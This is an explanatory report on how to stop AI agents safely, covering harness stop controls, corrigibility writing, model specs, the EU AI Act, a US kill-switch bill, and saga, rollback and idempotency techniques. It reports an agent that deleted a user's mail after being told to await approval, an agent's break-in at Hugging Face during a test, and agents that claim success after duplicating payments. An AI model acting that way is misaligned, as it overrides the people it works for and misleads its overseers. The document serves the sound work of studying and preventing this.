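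A harness can enforce a stop without anyone having to go to the computer. It can treat a button press, or a message consisting of the word "stop", as a command to itself and refuse the model's next tool call. That might not have been enough for Yue, because a single call can start a loop that deletes hundreds of messages. The harness therefore also has to end any programs the agent has started, which is a modest version of the fourth requirement in *Corrigibility*. The control also has to work from wherever the user is, because a stop button on the Mac mini was little help to someone holding a phone.

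Giving the agent a chance to tidy up would probably have made things worse. It was working as if its task was to clear out old mail, so tidying up would most obviously have meant deleting the rest. Halting it abruptly did little harm by comparison, because each deletion was complete in itself, so killing the processes left nothing half done.

Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered being told to wait for her approval. According to The Daily Star, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question had just repeated the instruction, so the reply is poor evidence of what was in the model's context while it was deleting. A stopped agent's account of what it has left unfinished calls for the same caution.

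### The case for tidying up first

An abrupt stop does more harm in many jobs than it does in an inbox. A program that is changing a shared file often sets a lock, a marker that keeps other programs from changing the file at the same time. If someone kills the program, the lock can stay behind, and other programs may be blocked from using the file until a person works out that the lock is safe to remove.

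Half-moved data can do more harm. Suppose an agent has moved 6,000 of a clinic's 10,000 patient records to a new system when someone stops it. A receptionist who searches only one system won't find many of the patients, and may create duplicate records or miss an allergy note. The clinic would be safer with all the records in one system, whether old or new.

A stop can also leave people with false information. The new wholesaler in the shop example is holding goods and expecting payment. If the agent stops without telling the wholesaler, the wholesaler may needlessly turn away another buyer. Two short messages could prevent this, and a considerate human assistant who had been told to drop the job would probably send them.

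The agent is well placed to do so because it has the message it sent, the list of codes it has changed and the plan for the rest. The shopkeeper may not know about the reservation. The original contractor has the same advantage on a building site.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, distinguishes switching an AI off from undoing what it has begun. His *Abortable plans* (2016) describes an imaginary AI that has to paint a car pink and starts by building tiny machines that copy themselves. If someone presses a shutdown button, the AI may save itself to disk and do nothing more while the machines go on copying themselves and painting. An AI with an abort button would have built the machines so that a single instruction made all of them, including the copies, quietly destroy themselves. The unfinished plan and the abort together should leave the world almost as it was.

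The idea is part of a wider discussion of AI that avoids large side effects. Arbital's *Low impact* illustrates the problem with the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted brooms keep filling a cauldron that is already full. An ordinary agent might similarly leave behind a scheduled task that emails customers every morning, and killing the agent would not cancel it.

Yudkowsky's proposal is demanding because the AI must prepare the abort before it takes the first step. An agent that plans its tidying up only after the stop may find that the old wholesaler has already given its delivery slot to somebody else. Going back may also be worse than going forward. In the basement example, the nearest stable stage was the completed floor, and the clinic might likewise do better to move the last 4,000 records than to bring back the first 6,000. The person who ordered the stop should make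 that choice, and may need an hour to do so.

The argument from knowledge is therefore weaker than it looks. The harness can block every tool call and still let the shopkeeper ask the model what it has open, and she can check the answer against the harness's record of the model's calls. This takes a few minutes, which is fine when the reservation lasts 48 hours but too slow if the agent is steering a vehicle or holding seats on a booking page that expires in five minutes. The case for automatic tidying up is strongest when harm would occur before a person could deal with it.

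### What developers have told their models about being stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models should use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to "human intent and oversight".

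OpenAI's revised Model Spec has a new section on oversight. According to the German news article *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), the model should remain correctable, disclose errors and risks, and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reads the section as a duty to actively support a shutdown and to make the model's actions easy to follow. A list of open transactions would be a good way to do both.

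Mowshowitz also mentions a new note that the model should not get round a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. This seems to mean that an agent told to stop may not pass the rest of the job to another agent. The rule on controlling and communicating side effects has also changed from a root-level rule, which neither users nor developers can override, to a user-level rule, which users can override. Mowshowitz regrets this, although according to an AI model he consulted it made no practical difference. The change seems sensible for stops, because a shopkeeper who wants everything to end immediately, whatever is left behind, should be able to insist on it.

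Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* says that if someone with the proper authority wants to stop an action already under way, or pause the model entirely, Claude should not use illegitimate means to prevent it, such as lying, sabotage or trying to copy itself elsewhere. Claude may still object openly as a conscientious objector, and need not take an active part in a project it finds morally abhorrent.

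That passage rules out resistance, but an agent that cancels a reservation after a stop order may be trying to help the person who gave the order. A model that has learned to accept a pause could still disagree with its user about whether the pause starts before or after the last email. It could object without taking further action on the task, for instance by telling the user that the wholesaler is expecting payment and asking whether to write to them.

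Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as these documents describe. OpenAI, quoted in Cornelißen's article, says that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A user who relies on the published rules is still making a request, which the model has been trained to honour but may not. The harness still needs its own way to stop the agent.

### A halt "in a safe state"

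The European Union's AI Act seems to require both a halt and an orderly finish. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Under paragraph 4(e), the overseer must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to intervene or to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. The shopkeeper's agent probably falls outside Article 14, because changing wholesalers is not a high-risk use.

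The phrase "safe state" makes sense for machinery such as a train, which is usually safe when it stands still with its brakes on. An aircraft in flight has no safe state to stop in, so its systems must keep working until it lands. An agent can be like either, depending on its job. An agent that drafts letters is safe as soon as it stops. One that has moved half the clinic's records may have no safe state within easy reach, and one that has told forty people forty different things may have none that it can reach without help. A critic of Article 14 can reasonably object that it assumes a safe state that some agents don't have.

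One reply is that the phrase requires designers to find or create a safe state, for example by moving the records in batches that each leave the clinic with a usable system. If they can't, perhaps the system should not be doing the job. On this reading, Article 14 limits which jobs a high-risk agent may do without close supervision. This demands more than fitting a stop button, and it is unclear whether regulators will adopt it.

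Machine builders already have categories for this choice. The international standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, defines a category 0 stop as cutting the power at once. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to rest, then cuts it. An emergency stop may be of either kind, depending on a risk assessment. A heavy saw blade, for instance, may stop sooner if the motor brakes it than if it loses power and spins down.

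But the saw's engineers settled the braking sequence as part of its design, before anyone switched the saw on. A language model asked to bring itself to a safe state would be working out how to stop afresh each time.

### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

The main American proposal deals much less with what a stopped system leaves behind. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop running a model, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. It covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days.

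Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, describes it as requiring companies to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down a system. The bill's wording is a little weaker. It lists throttling (slowing a system or limiting its use) among the graduated measures that the department must consider when it writes the rules, but does not require companies to be able to do it.

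The provision in the same list that comes closest to an orderly stop is moving operations that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version. The department must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. If a serious incident occurred, the department could order a company to act in proportion to the danger. The company would then have to preserve the model and its records, tell operators and users, as far as practicable, how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had obeyed.

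Preserving the records would help people find out afterwards what an agent had been doing, much like the photographs of a building site. But the bill has no rule on unfinished tasks or open transactions. Users would learn "as soon as practicable" how the order affected them, but the bill doesn't require any warning before the stop. Lieu's statement gave financial transactions as an example of what AI systems now carry out. If 100,000 agents were using a model when its company stopped running it, and one in fifty had a task or transaction open, 2,000 jobs would break off at once.

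The bill could even discourage companies from letting agents tidy up, because interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down is one of the incidents that would allow the department to act. An agent that made five more tool calls after such an instruction might have been releasing locks, but a company facing a fine of up to $20 million a day for violating an emergency order would want to avoid a dispute over what the agent was doing.

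There are good reasons to halt first. The bill is about disasters, such as unintended conduct that kills ten people or does $100 million of damage, and a few thousand broken bookings do little harm by comparison. The department must also publish, within 180 days, voluntary standards for shutting systems down. Those standards would be a good place for rules on warning users and closing transactions in less urgent cases.

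The bill has not become law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, and that Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ended. The article also noted a gap in the bill, which covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The sponsors had cited an OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

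A separate Senate effort has made no more progress. In *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, Stanciuc (2026) reported the Louisiana Republican's plans in September and found no timetable for a vote. A few days later, the Senate blocked Kennedy's attempt to speed up his bill, according to the blog post *Senate BLOCKS AI 'kill switch' bill* (Mark, 2026).

### Closing steps settled in advance

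Ordinary software has long used a compromise between halting at once and tidying up. Kubernetes, a system that many companies use to run programs on groups of servers, signals a program to shut down, waits up to 30 seconds by default, and then kills it if it is still running. During that time the program can run closing steps that its developers wrote beforehand, such as saving a file or disconnecting from a database, but it can't extend the deadline.

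Something similar would work for agents if the harness ran the closing steps and the model had no part in choosing them. The person who sets up the agent would write a short list of these steps before the job starts. When the agent is stopped, the harness would block the model's tool calls, end the programs the agent has started, work through the list within a fixed time and record each step.

The list also has an advantage when a company shuts down the model itself, which the Kill Switch Act would require it to be able to do. If the harness runs on the user's own computer, it can still release a lock or send a prepared message after the shutdown, when the model can no longer tidy up.

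| Who acts after the stop | What happens in the shop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The reservation lapses after 48 hours, and the wholesaler hears nothing | Some harm arrives before a person can act |
| The harness, from a fixed list | It tells the wholesaler that the order is on hold and warns the shopkeeper about the deadline | It can deal only with things it has recorded |
| The agent, without its tools | It lists the changed codes and the promise of payment | The list may be wrong |
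| A second agent | It reads the record and proposes repairs | It may share the first agent's faults |
| The agent, with its tools | It takes whatever steps it thinks will close the job | It may carry on with the job |

These arrangements can be combined. The harness could run its list, the original agent could then describe what is left, and the shopkeeper could approve any repairs one at a time. A second agent is more useful than a second contractor would be on a building site, because it can read the whole record in seconds. But if both agents use the same model, the second may overlook the same mistakes as the first.

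The list needs to be written with care, because even a closing step that only gives up a commitment can do harm. If the harness automatically cancelled the reservation, the shop would have no stock coming, because the agent has already cancelled the standing order with the old wholesaler. Telling people about the stop is usually safer than undoing things, because it leaves the choice open. Refunds, deletions and new orders should wait for the shopkeeper.

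A fixed list also misses anything the harness doesn't recognize. The harness can record a reservation the agent made through a booking tool, but it may miss a promise the agent made partway through an email. The agent can help identify such promises after its tools are removed, as long as somebody also reads the emails.

Some writers of such lists will want two buttons, one for an emergency and one for a change of mind. The second could allow the agent a few closing steps, since the user still trusts it. That seems reasonable if the harness enforces the time limit and a second press halts everything. If the user gives only a plain "stop", the harness should assume an emergency. Yue's messages had gone unanswered for three minutes when she ran to the Mac mini, and she was in no position to choose between two buttons.

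An agent that controls something physical needs a different list. If it runs the basement pumps, halting at once could flood the excavation, so the harness should hand the pumps to a simple automatic controller and phone the person on call. If there is no such controller or person, the mistake was giving the agent control of the pumps, and a stop button can't fix that.

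## Arranging an agent's work so that it can be stopped at any point

Whether to halt at once or tidy up first matters most when halting would leave a mess. An engineer can prevent much of the mess by arranging the job beforehand so that, whenever the stop comes, the work is close to a sound state and there is a record of how to reach it. Database designers worked out most of the methods decades ago, because a computer can lose power at any moment without a chance to tidy up.

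### All or nothing

A bank transfer takes $100 from one account and adds it to another. If the computer fails between the two changes, the $100 disappears. Databases prevent this by grouping the changes into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. Before making each change, the database typically records the change and the old value in a log. After a crash, it uses the log to reapply any missing changes from finished transactions and restore the old values for unfinished ones.

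In *The Transaction Concept* (1981), the computer scientist Jim Gray traced the idea of a transaction to contract law, where a deal binds either everyone or no one. One of his examples was a wedding, where the minister asks both partners before declaring them married. A transaction takes effect when it commits. Until then, the system can abort it and leave no trace. After that, it can only be corrected with a compensating transaction, such as paying the difference to someone who received too little. Bookkeepers had long followed the same rule, correcting a wrong entry with a new one instead of altering the original.

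Gray divided a computer's actions into three classes:

- **Unprotected** actions need no undoing, e.g. writing to a temporary file.
- **Protected** actions are ones the system can undo, and must undo if the transaction aborts. Changing a database record is the usual case.
- **Real** actions are ones nobody can undo. His examples were a cash dispenser paying out and the movement of an aeroplane's wing.

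In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, he added drilling a hole in a piece of metal and firing a missile.

A system should hold back real actions until the transaction commits, so a cash machine pays out only once the withdrawal is certain. The machine should also record that it has paid and ignore any repeat of the order, because a computer restarting after a crash could otherwise make it pay twice. Gray recommended this precaution for every device that acts on the physical world.

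An agent's work contains all three classes. Its scratch notes are unprotected, the shop's product codes are protected, and an email to the wholesaler is real. The harness could therefore let the agent edit the codes freely but hold its emails until the end.

### Sagas

Making the agent's whole job one transaction would be the simplest plan, since a stop would abort it and the database would restore everything, but this could lock records for too long. An agent may work all day, and a database often locks the records that an unfinished transaction has changed. If the agent kept every product code locked until it had finished switching wholesalers, customers might be unable to buy anything for hours.

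*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses this problem for long database jobs by splitting each job into a series of short transactions, called a saga, and letting other work run between them. The system guarantees that either every step succeeds or compensating transactions amend whatever has been done. DevPath's course page *Long-Lived Transactions and Sagas* labels the steps T1 to Tn and gives each step Ti its own compensation Ci. If the job stops after step k, the compensations run in reverse, from Ck to C1, because later steps may depend on earlier ones, just as a contractor takes scaffolding down from the top.

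The change of wholesaler could be a saga of four steps. Suppose that this time the new wholesaler wants a $400 deposit.

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Reserve the first delivery from the new wholesaler | C1: cancel the reservation |
| T2 | Change the product codes | C2: restore the old codes from the log |
| T3 | Pay the $400 deposit | C3: ask for a refund |
| T4 | Cancel the standing order with the old wholesaler | C4: ask for it to be reinstated |

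If the shopkeeper stops the agent after T2 and wants to go back, the full trace is:

T1 → T2 → stop → C2 → C1

Steps that are hard to compensate should generally come as late as the job allows. The agent in the original example cancelled the standing order first. In this arrangement, the old wholesaler keeps delivering until the last step, so the shop has a supplier no matter when the agent is stopped.

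A saga provides weaker guarantees than a transaction. Other people can see and use the result of each step as soon as it commits, so a customer may place an order under a new product code before C2 restores the old one. C2 must then also handle that order. The compensations bring the shop to an acceptable state, which may differ from the one it started in.

The shopkeeper can also finish a saga instead of reversing it. After T3, for instance, completing T4 may be easier than chasing a refund.

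### Copies, staging, logs and keys

Agent systems have borrowed several ways of making a stop less harmful. One is to work on an isolated copy. The agent moving the clinic's 10,000 patient records, for example, could instead have copied them while the clinic kept using the old system, then switched the clinic over in one step at the end. If the agent were stopped after 6,000 records, the receptionist would still have a complete old system, and someone would have to delete the partial copy. This method requires extra storage and a way to carry across any changes that staff make to the old records before the switch.

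Staging means preparing an action and committing it later. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Cordon that holds an agent's outgoing actions in an outbox and checks them together before releasing them. Some outside services also offer staging. A hotel can reserve a sum on a guest's card and collect it later, and the new wholesaler's 48-hour hold works similarly. If an agent is stopped after placing a hold, it is better if the hold lapses by itself, because nobody has to remember to cancel it.

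A log is most useful if the harness records each action before sending it, then records the reply. An entry with no reply shows which action may still be open, even if the process stopped right after writing that entry.

The harness can also attach an idempotency key, a unique label for one intended action. A service that supports these keys carries out the action at most once per key and answers any repeat with the original result.

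Most of these tools exist to help an agent recover from crashes, so they can do the wrong thing after a deliberate stop. Cloudflare's *Durable recovery* describes an agent framework called Think, which saves the partial output and schedules a continuation if a server interrupts the agent partway through a reply. That helps after a crash, but a user who has pressed stop does not want the agent to start again. Developers can have Think save the output without continuing, and a harness needs to do the same whenever a person ordered the stop.

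Think also marks an interrupted tool call as having ended in an error, so the model does not silently run it again. This is safer than leaving a gap in the record, but "error" may suggest that nothing happened, even though a payment, for example, could have gone through. "Outcome unknown" would be a more accurate label.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes checking an agent at seven points, from forming a plan to writing the final record of what it did. At each point the system can pause, defer the action, roll back, ask a person, change the action or reduce the agent's permissions. Tallam has tested the core that makes these decisions, but not the whole design with a working agent.

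### Systems that roll an agent back

SagaLLM (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to language-model agents. According to *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), SagaLLM writes the compensating actions while constructing the workflow, saves checkpoints as the work proceeds, and runs the compensations in reverse order if a step fails. Preparing them early is sensible because a person can read them before the agent acts. But a language model writes them and may misjudge what would offset an action.

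STRATUS handles faults in cloud computing services, where an attempted repair can make an outage worse. It divides repairs into short transactions and takes a checkpoint for each. A separate undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken, with the latest on top. The system scores the fault's severity and uses the score to decide whether to commit the repair or have the undo agent reverse it. The harness could also use such a stack after a person stops the agent, since it shows what to reverse and in which order.

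Kang and colleagues tested a simplified check modelled on SagaLLM's list of compensations. They gave six language models simulated customer-service jobs for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The check raised the average task score in seven of the 18 combinations of model and kind of job, and lowered it in the other eleven. The two models that scored highest without the check scored lower with it on all three kinds of job. This suggests that such safeguards can hinder a capable agent. However, the results are weak evidence about SagaLLM itself, because the check was an adaptation, and task scores do not measure how much harm the check prevented.

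The results for *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) are much better. Each time the model is about to decide on its next step, the system saves a checkpoint of the text the model is working from and the files in its workspace. If the agent concludes that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint from a list and writes a short note on what it has learned. The system restores the text and files, adds the note, and lets the agent carry on from there. It takes earlier tool results from its log instead of running the tools again.

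AgentRewind was tested on 82 engineering tasks, each with five to twelve requirements hidden from the agent. After each failed submission, the agent learned only the first requirement it had missed. With GPT-5.4, an agent that simply kept going completed 62.2% of the tasks, and one with AgentRewind completed 87.8%. The improvement was between 16 and 26 percentage points in all three harnesses tested.

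One task involved Astropy, a software library for astronomers. The agent had to repair the library and catalogue a set of image files without changing six deliberately damaged files. With each method, the agent first ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting that overwrote those six files. The agent that kept going never recovered the originals. The agent that started from scratch after every failure got the files back but lost its repairs each time, and had still not finished after 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to the moment before the catalogue program ran, kept the repairs and completed the task.

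These tasks favour rewinding, because many contain steps that ordinary tools cannot reverse. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test created by other researchers, AgentRewind raised the success rate only from 78.7% to 83.1%. The agent also had a program that alerted it when its work was wrong, which the shopkeeper's agent would not have.

In experiments that removed one part of AgentRewind at a time, success fell to 43.9% when the system restored the text but left the files as they were, well below the rate for not rewinding at all. The agent then has lost part of its record of changes that are still in place. Rewinding always creates this problem for anything outside the workspace, because AgentRewind cannot undo network requests or dealings with other companies. If the shopkeeper's agent went back to a checkpoint before T1, the wholesaler would still be holding the goods.

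### What the agent should remember

Without the notes on what the agent had learned, AgentRewind's success rate fell to 51.2%, since the agent could repeat the same mistake. But keeping everything the agent knew is also risky, because much of it is false once the agent's changes are undone.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, September 2026) gives a rule for what an agent should remember after a rollback. The agent should keep the goal, lessons about how its surroundings work, a history of earlier attempts and an explanation of the latest failure. It should drop every claim about the current state and read that from the restored checkpoint instead. For example, the shopkeeper's agent may remember that the new wholesaler's form rejects codes longer than eight characters. If it had changed 400 codes before the rollback, it should remember those changes only as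 part of an earlier attempt, since the rollback undid them.

In their system, a second model also reviews the work at intervals, so recovery does not depend on the agent detecting its own mistake. The system returns to the latest checkpoint that does not contain the cause of the failure, which keeps as much good work as possible. Across three sets of long tasks, its average success rate was up to 6.57 percentage points higher than those of the methods they compared it with.

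The rule needs an exception for outside effects, because a rollback doesn't undo a payment. Wang and colleagues cite a security study in which restoring an agent from a checkpoint led to a double payment. They also describe a remedy called ACRFence, which keeps a log of irreversible actions outside the checkpoints. If a restored agent requests one of them again, the system can return the recorded result without repeating the action. The shopkeeper's agent could check the same kind of log to see that the reservation still exists.

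A rollback also doesn't fix a bad plan. Wang and colleagues had a language model examine 95 failed runs. It classified 35 as fixable by restoring the agent's own state alone to just before the first error. It attributed another 56 to faults in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would probably have made the same mistake again. This fits the result for AgentRewind without its notes.

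### A payment request with no reply

The hardest time to stop an agent is between sending a payment request and receiving the reply. If the shopkeeper presses stop one second after the harness sends the $400 deposit, the harness can't yet distinguish between three possibilities: the request never reached the payment service, the service is still processing it, or the payment went through but the reply is delayed or lost.

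The harness should block new tool calls immediately but keep listening for the reply to a call already sent, since killing the whole process could lose a reply that was about to arrive. If no reply comes, the harness can resend the request or ask the service what happened.

| What happened to the first request | Send it again without a key | Ask the service once | Send it again with the same key |
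|---|---|---|---|
| It never arrived | She pays $400 | "No payment", which is right | She pays $400 |
| It went through, but the reply was lost | She pays $800 | The service reports a $400 payment | She pays $400 |
| The service is still processing it | She pays $800 in the end | "No payment", which soon becomes wrong | She pays $400 |

In a diagram from the November 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, blindly retrying creates a duplicate payment, while asking the service leaves the question unresolved until evidence is available from the service. The diagram is an illustration, not an experimental result, because almost none of the runs they examined interacted with an outside system.

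Two other studies did measure the difference, in simulated services. In the main experiment of *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), the connection failed after an action had taken effect but before the agent received confirmation. When two small models retried without checking, they duplicated the action in 53% of trials. Larger commercial models did no better, at 66% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 51% for GLM-5.2. On four of the tasks, the commercial models recovered 43% of the time when they simply retried and 75% when they checked first.

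*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models in nearly 26,000 trials and found that checking before a retry does not always prevent duplicate actions. When an action had taken effect and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models almost always checked before acting, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of trials. When the request was still in progress, they duplicated the action in 56% of trials, because they checked, found nothing, and sent the request again before the first one took effect.

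Li proved that no method based only on checking can always avoid duplicates unless the service guarantees a maximum delay. Suppose an agent resends a payment whenever it has found no trace of it for ten minutes. If a request takes eleven minutes to appear, the agent cannot distinguish it from a lost one at the ten-minute mark, so it resends the payment and the shopkeeper pays twice. If the agent waits an hour instead, the same thing happens with requests that take longer than an hour.

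Waiting works well if the delay is short and known. When every late request took 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of trials right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour got 84% right and took an average of 50 minutes per trial. When every service supported keys and the harness attached them, 94% of trials were right and took a minute and a half. The remaining failures came from agents that sent the first request without a key or made up a new key for the second. The harness should create the key itself and keep it in the log, since a model that writes the request again may well word it differently.

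A stop changes what the harness should do with this evidence, because both studies asked agents to complete the action exactly once, and the shopkeeper may no longer want to pay at all. Resending with the same key prevents a double payment, but if the first request never arrived it makes a payment she has just tried to stop. Resending is therefore right if she wants to continue with the job. If she wants to abandon it, the harness should do the following:

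1. Mark the payment "outcome unknown" in the log.
2. Ask the service about the payment, using the key or another reference.
3. If the payment went through, tell her and offer to request a refund.
4. If the service finds nothing, treat that as provisional and ask again later, until its maximum processing time has passed or a person at the company confirms that no payment is coming.

Asking a person is often better than relying on an out-of-date list. In Li's trials, the strongest models duplicated actions less often on services that offered no way to check (13%) than on those that did (28% to 31%), because without a list they usually asked a human operator. The agent's own report is a poor substitute, since the agent said it had completed the task in 90% of the trials that produced a duplicate.

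A stop in the middle of a compound action is even harder to recover from. On four tasks, Sah and colleagues interrupted such an action when only part of it had taken effect. Blind retry, keys and a local log failed every time. Checking first succeeded in 26% of trials, but all the successes came from one task, where the agent could look up whether a new cloud service already existed. On another task, a lock file left by the interruption blocked every further attempt. Building a job from small steps that each have a clear end is a good idea because a key guards only against repeating a whole action and doesn't help when an action is half done.

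### Services that offer no undo

However, much of an agent's work depends on companies that offer none of this. Of the twelve services in the main test by Sah and colleagues, only three recognized keys. Many companies have no way to prepare an order and confirm it later, and no service can undo an email that forty people have already read.

Putting the steps in a careful order deals with some of these cases, such as the old wholesaler's standing order. But an agent often needs a reply from someone outside before it can continue. If the rest of the job depends on whether the wholesaler stocks a certain lamp, the agent can't wait until the end to send the email asking about it. It can ask early and put off any promise to buy.

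A stricter approach is to refuse actions that have no known undo. Kang and colleagues built a check that looks for a way to reverse each proposed action and blocks the action if there is none, or if the best one is too burdensome. The average task score rose in eight of their 18 combinations of model and task, but for the two strongest models it fell in five out of six. On the shop tasks, both of these models' scores fell by more than 0.2 on a scale from zero to one, about half of what each had scored without the check. A shop has to make irreversible payments to restock, so it seems better to ask a person about such steps than to forbid them.

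Service providers could do more to prevent duplicates. When Li added keys to every service and changed nothing else, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%, because agents used the keys in 98% of trials without prompting. Sah and colleagues found a similar effect with the two commercial models, whose recovery rate rose from 33% to 97% once every service recognized keys. A shopkeeper can't make her wholesaler add keys, but a large customer might ask for them in its contract.

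### Compensations that fail

A compensation is itself an action and can fail, for example if the refund period has ended or the service is down. A failure partway through the reversal leaves the work in a state that nobody planned for. If each compensation works 98% of the time and failures are independent, a saga that has to reverse 20 steps will reverse all of them only about 67% of the time.

Retrying helps with brief faults, provided that repeating a compensation does no harm. "Set the code to its old value" is safe to run twice, but "refund $400" is safe only if the request carries a key that lets the payment service recognize a repeat. If each failed compensation gets one independent second attempt, the chance of reversing all 20 rises to about 99%. Second attempts are rarely independent, though, because a service that is down will probably still be down a minute later. If the retry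 also fails, the harness should leave the remaining entries in the log and call a person, who can see from them how far the reversal got.

An engineer can also test C1 to C4 on a copy of the shop before the agent starts, which is impossible if a model invents them after the stop. The test won't show whether the old wholesaler would agree to reinstate an order, so some compensations remain requests. A table like the one above should mark these, since C4, unlike C2, depends on somebody else's goodwill.

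### The cost of staging

Holding actions back delays them, and they may no longer be right when they are carried out. A price that was right when the agent prepared an order may be wrong when the harness releases it, so somebody has to check it again. Human approval takes even longer. If a shopkeeper takes two minutes to approve each of 40 emails and the agent waits each time, the job takes 80 minutes longer.

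She could review all 40 together at the end while the agent works on something else, though she may read the last ten less carefully. The purely technical safeguards take much less time. In Tallam's tests, deciding whether to allow an action took under ten microseconds. Keys even saved time in Li's trials with late requests, where the average fell from 2.9 simulated minutes to 0.9, presumably because agents could resend safely instead of investigating.

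The size of each step is also a compromise between the time spent on confirmations and the amount of work a stop can interrupt. If the clinic confirmed each of its 10,000 records separately, at two seconds each, the confirmations alone would take more than five and a half hours. Confirming them in batches of 100 would take about three minutes, and a stop would interrupt at most 100 records.

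## What can be undone, and how well agents handle a stop

Some people want a stopped agent to halt at once, others want it to tidy up first, and others would prepare the job for a stop beforehand. They disagree partly about how much of an agent's work can be undone and how well agents behave when interrupted. An abrupt halt does little lasting harm if most actions are easy to reverse, and letting agents tidy up is less risky if they handle interruptions well. If neither is true, most of the protection has to come from preparation.

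### Four classes of action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions by what it takes to undo them.

| Class | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a file, searching for flights |
| Reversible | Another action undoes it exactly | Creating a file, which the agent can delete |
| Compensable | Nothing undoes it exactly, but a further action makes the result acceptable | Sending an email and then a correction, or booking a ticket and cancelling it for a fee |
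| Irreversible | No further action helps, or the cost is prohibitive | A settled payment, or deleting the only copy of some data |

They call the read-only class "idempotent", which is a little confusing because programmers normally use the word for any action that is safe to repeat, including some that change data. The other three classes refine Jim Gray's older scheme, which put sending an email and firing a missile in the same class of "real" actions, even though a second email can often repair the harm done by the first.

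Whether an action can be undone can change with time and circumstances. A deleted file can be restored while a backup exists. A deposit that is refundable until Friday cannot be refunded on Saturday. Similarly, a builder can wash fresh concrete out of a mould but needs a breaker to remove it the next day.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that an agent's past actions limit how far it can adapt to new instructions. The harness can always cut back the text the model works from to an earlier point, but even a much better model can't unsend an email. Past actions limit the agent less only if somebody changes the tools, for example by adding a way to cancel an order, or moves the irreversible steps to the end of the job. This is a strong argument for preparation, however good the models become.

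### Where to go back to

When a user changes the instructions partway through a job, Zhai and colleagues measure the cost of adapting as:

cost of adapting = compensation + abandoned work

Compensation is the effort of offsetting earlier actions. Abandoned work is the effort the agent had already put into steps it now throws away.

To keep the total low, the agent looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions and returns to the point just before it. Suppose an agent is organizing a company dinner. It does research and writes drafts in the first eight steps, then emails everyone a proposal for an indoor dinner in the ninth. The user then asks for an outdoor barbecue. The agent keeps the first eight steps, sends a correction and replans the rest.

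The proof is short. If the agent goes back less far, a conflicting action stays in place. If it goes back further, it saves nothing on either cost. The point just before the conflict is therefore at least as cheap as any other that works. The argument rests on three assumptions:

1. Whether the earlier work fits the new instructions depends only on its compensable and irreversible actions.
2. Going back further never makes compensation cheaper.
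3. Going back further never reduces the amount of abandoned work.

Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption would fail if a company gave a discount for cancelling several bookings together. The first is shakier, because a reversible change can still do harm if it stays in place. Suppose the shopkeeper's agent changes the product codes on her website and then cancels the old wholesaler, but she decides to keep that wholesaler. The rule takes the agent back to just before the cancellation and leaves the new codes on the website. The algorithm checks only compensable and irreversible actions for conflicts, so it would not check the codes, though the model might detect the problem when it plans the rest of the job.

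The rule can also undo too much. If the agent booked a photographer after sending the dinner proposal, the rule cancels the photographer along with the indoor dinner, even though a barbecue needs one too. The proof shows only that the rule picks the best single point to return to. A person with the list of actions could often do better by undoing some and keeping others.

### The StreamBench tests

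Zhai and colleagues tested the rule on StreamBench, a set of three simulated office jobs: planning an event, arranging travel and publishing a report. Each job has 12 to 15 steps. The instructions changed partway through, and a second model scored the result from 1 to 5. The main experiment had 1,008 runs, all with the model DeepSeek-V3.

| Response to the change | Average quality | Wasted steps per run |
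|---|---|---|
| Agent knows about the change from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Return to just before the conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Carry on under the new instructions, undoing nothing | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 |

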